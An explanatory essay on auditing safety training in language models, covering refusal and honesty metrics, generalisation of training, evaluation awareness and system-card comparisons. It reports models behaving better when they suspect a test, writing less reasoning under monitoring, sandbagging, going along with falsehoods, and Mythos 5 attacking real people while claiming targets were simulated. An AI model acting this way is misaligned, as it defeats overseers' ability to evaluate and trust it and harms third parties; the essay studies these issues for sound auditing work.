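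To audit refusal, an auditor needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Suppose a model refused 95 of 100 harmful requests and 4 of 100 harmless ones before a round of fine-tuning, and refuses 97 and 40 afterwards. An auditor who tested only harmful requests would see a slight improvement and miss that the model has become worse at telling the two apart.

Honesty needs a similar breakdown, because a model can give a wrong answer or admit that it doesn't know. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. These invented figures show how a net score can hide such a change:

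| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| After | 58 | 18 | 24 | 40 |

The net score is the same, but the number of false statements has almost doubled. This could be a serious decline for a laboratory that acts on every answer.

A product's instructions to a model can hide a loss of safety in the model's weights. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and writes that it largely dealt with them by updating the instructions the model receives on its chat website. A developer who uses the model without those instructions may still encounter the regressions.

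A safeguard can also make a product less safe. paddo quotes Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.1 with its substitutes behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone. The substitutes sometimes answered requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

### Good results close to the training examples

Safety training usually improves behaviour on cases like those in the training data. An auditor wants to know whether the improvement extends further.

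Kutasov and colleagues tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). One test put a model in fictional dilemmas and counted how often it misbehaved. Training on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on it, but not on separate audits of its behaviour. Training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better and cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is a different task from facing a dilemma itself. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped.

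A model trained on cases like the test may have learned to recognise that kind of case. Suppose model B accessed forbidden files in 40% of office scenarios, and its developer then trained it on office scenarios until the rate fell to 1%. If the rate in hospital and shipyard scenarios stays at 40%, model B has learned little beyond how to behave in office scenarios, even though the developer could truthfully report a 39-point improvement on them.

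The auditor therefore needs some scenarios that pose the same underlying choice as the training examples in a different setting, and others that differ in both choice and setting. The developer should not see either set before training ends. An automated search for side effects can suggest situations that nobody thought to include.

### When one version suspects a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. If one version recognises tests more often than the other, comparing their results can be misleading even though both were given the same test.

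Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, $m_s$ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and $m_u$ its rate in the others. The test measures

$$m = a\,m_s + (1-a)\,m_u$$

Suppose model B misbehaves in 2% of runs when it suspects a test and in 20% when it does not. Safety training changes neither rate, but raises the share of suspicious runs from 30% to 90%:

| | Runs with suspicion | Measured misbehaviour |
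|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 14.6% |
| After training | 90% | 3.8% |

Measured misbehaviour falls by almost 11 percentage points, but both versions would misbehave 20% of the time in real use, where they would have no reason to suspect a test.

Leading models now often suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's account of the AI Security Institute's report. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

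Versions of Claude differ in how often suspicion affects what they do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, takes these figures from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. They come from an examination of the models' internal activity during behavioural tests:

| Model | Tests in which suspicion appeared to shape a choice |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
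| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 32% |

The 43% and the Institute's 96% are compatible, because the tests were different and a model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on it. cheema objects that the card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour. Without those, a reader cannot tell how much of the difference between two versions to discount.

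XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They reportedly disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models were aware of the evaluation.

A model that suspects it is in a simulation can still do real harm. During one of the Institute's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The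 researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a simulation, because the suspicion may have caused it.

Comparing only the runs without suspicion would not fully solve the problem, because models don't always write their suspicions down, and the scenarios a model recognises as tests may differ in other ways from those it doesn't. A stronger check is to give both versions the same scenario with and without signs of a test, and measure how much each version's behaviour changes. If model B behaves well only when the signs are present, the test score greatly overstates what its safety training has achieved. The same check could help reveal sandbagging on tests of dangerous knowledge.

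### What system cards compare

Developers' system cards now contain many comparisons, mostly between one release and another. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic compares refusals, honesty and capabilities with those of earlier Claude models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and more often went along with instructions to state minor falsehoods. 凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and that OpenAI reported a marked drop in how well monitors can use GPT-6 Astra's reasoning.

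Comparisons between releases help customers decide whether to upgrade, but they can't isolate the effect of safety training, because gains from other changes to the model can hide any loss of capability that the training caused.

The September card does not appear to fill this gap. Its results come from the final versions unless it states otherwise, and no heading in its capabilities chapter mentions a comparison of results before and after safety training. The card does identify whether each test used Fable or Mythos, so readers can separate the effect of the product's safeguards from the model's own performance.

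Anthropic already has some of what it would need to make the missing comparison. The card mentions saved versions from different points in training and a helpful-only version, and states that outside evaluators test versions with safety training, without it, or both. A helpful-only version may not be the checkpoint from just before safety training, since a developer might train it separately. But running the same chemistry and mathematics benchmarks on it would give readers at least a rough estimate of the alignment tax, which the finished model's scores alone cannot provide.
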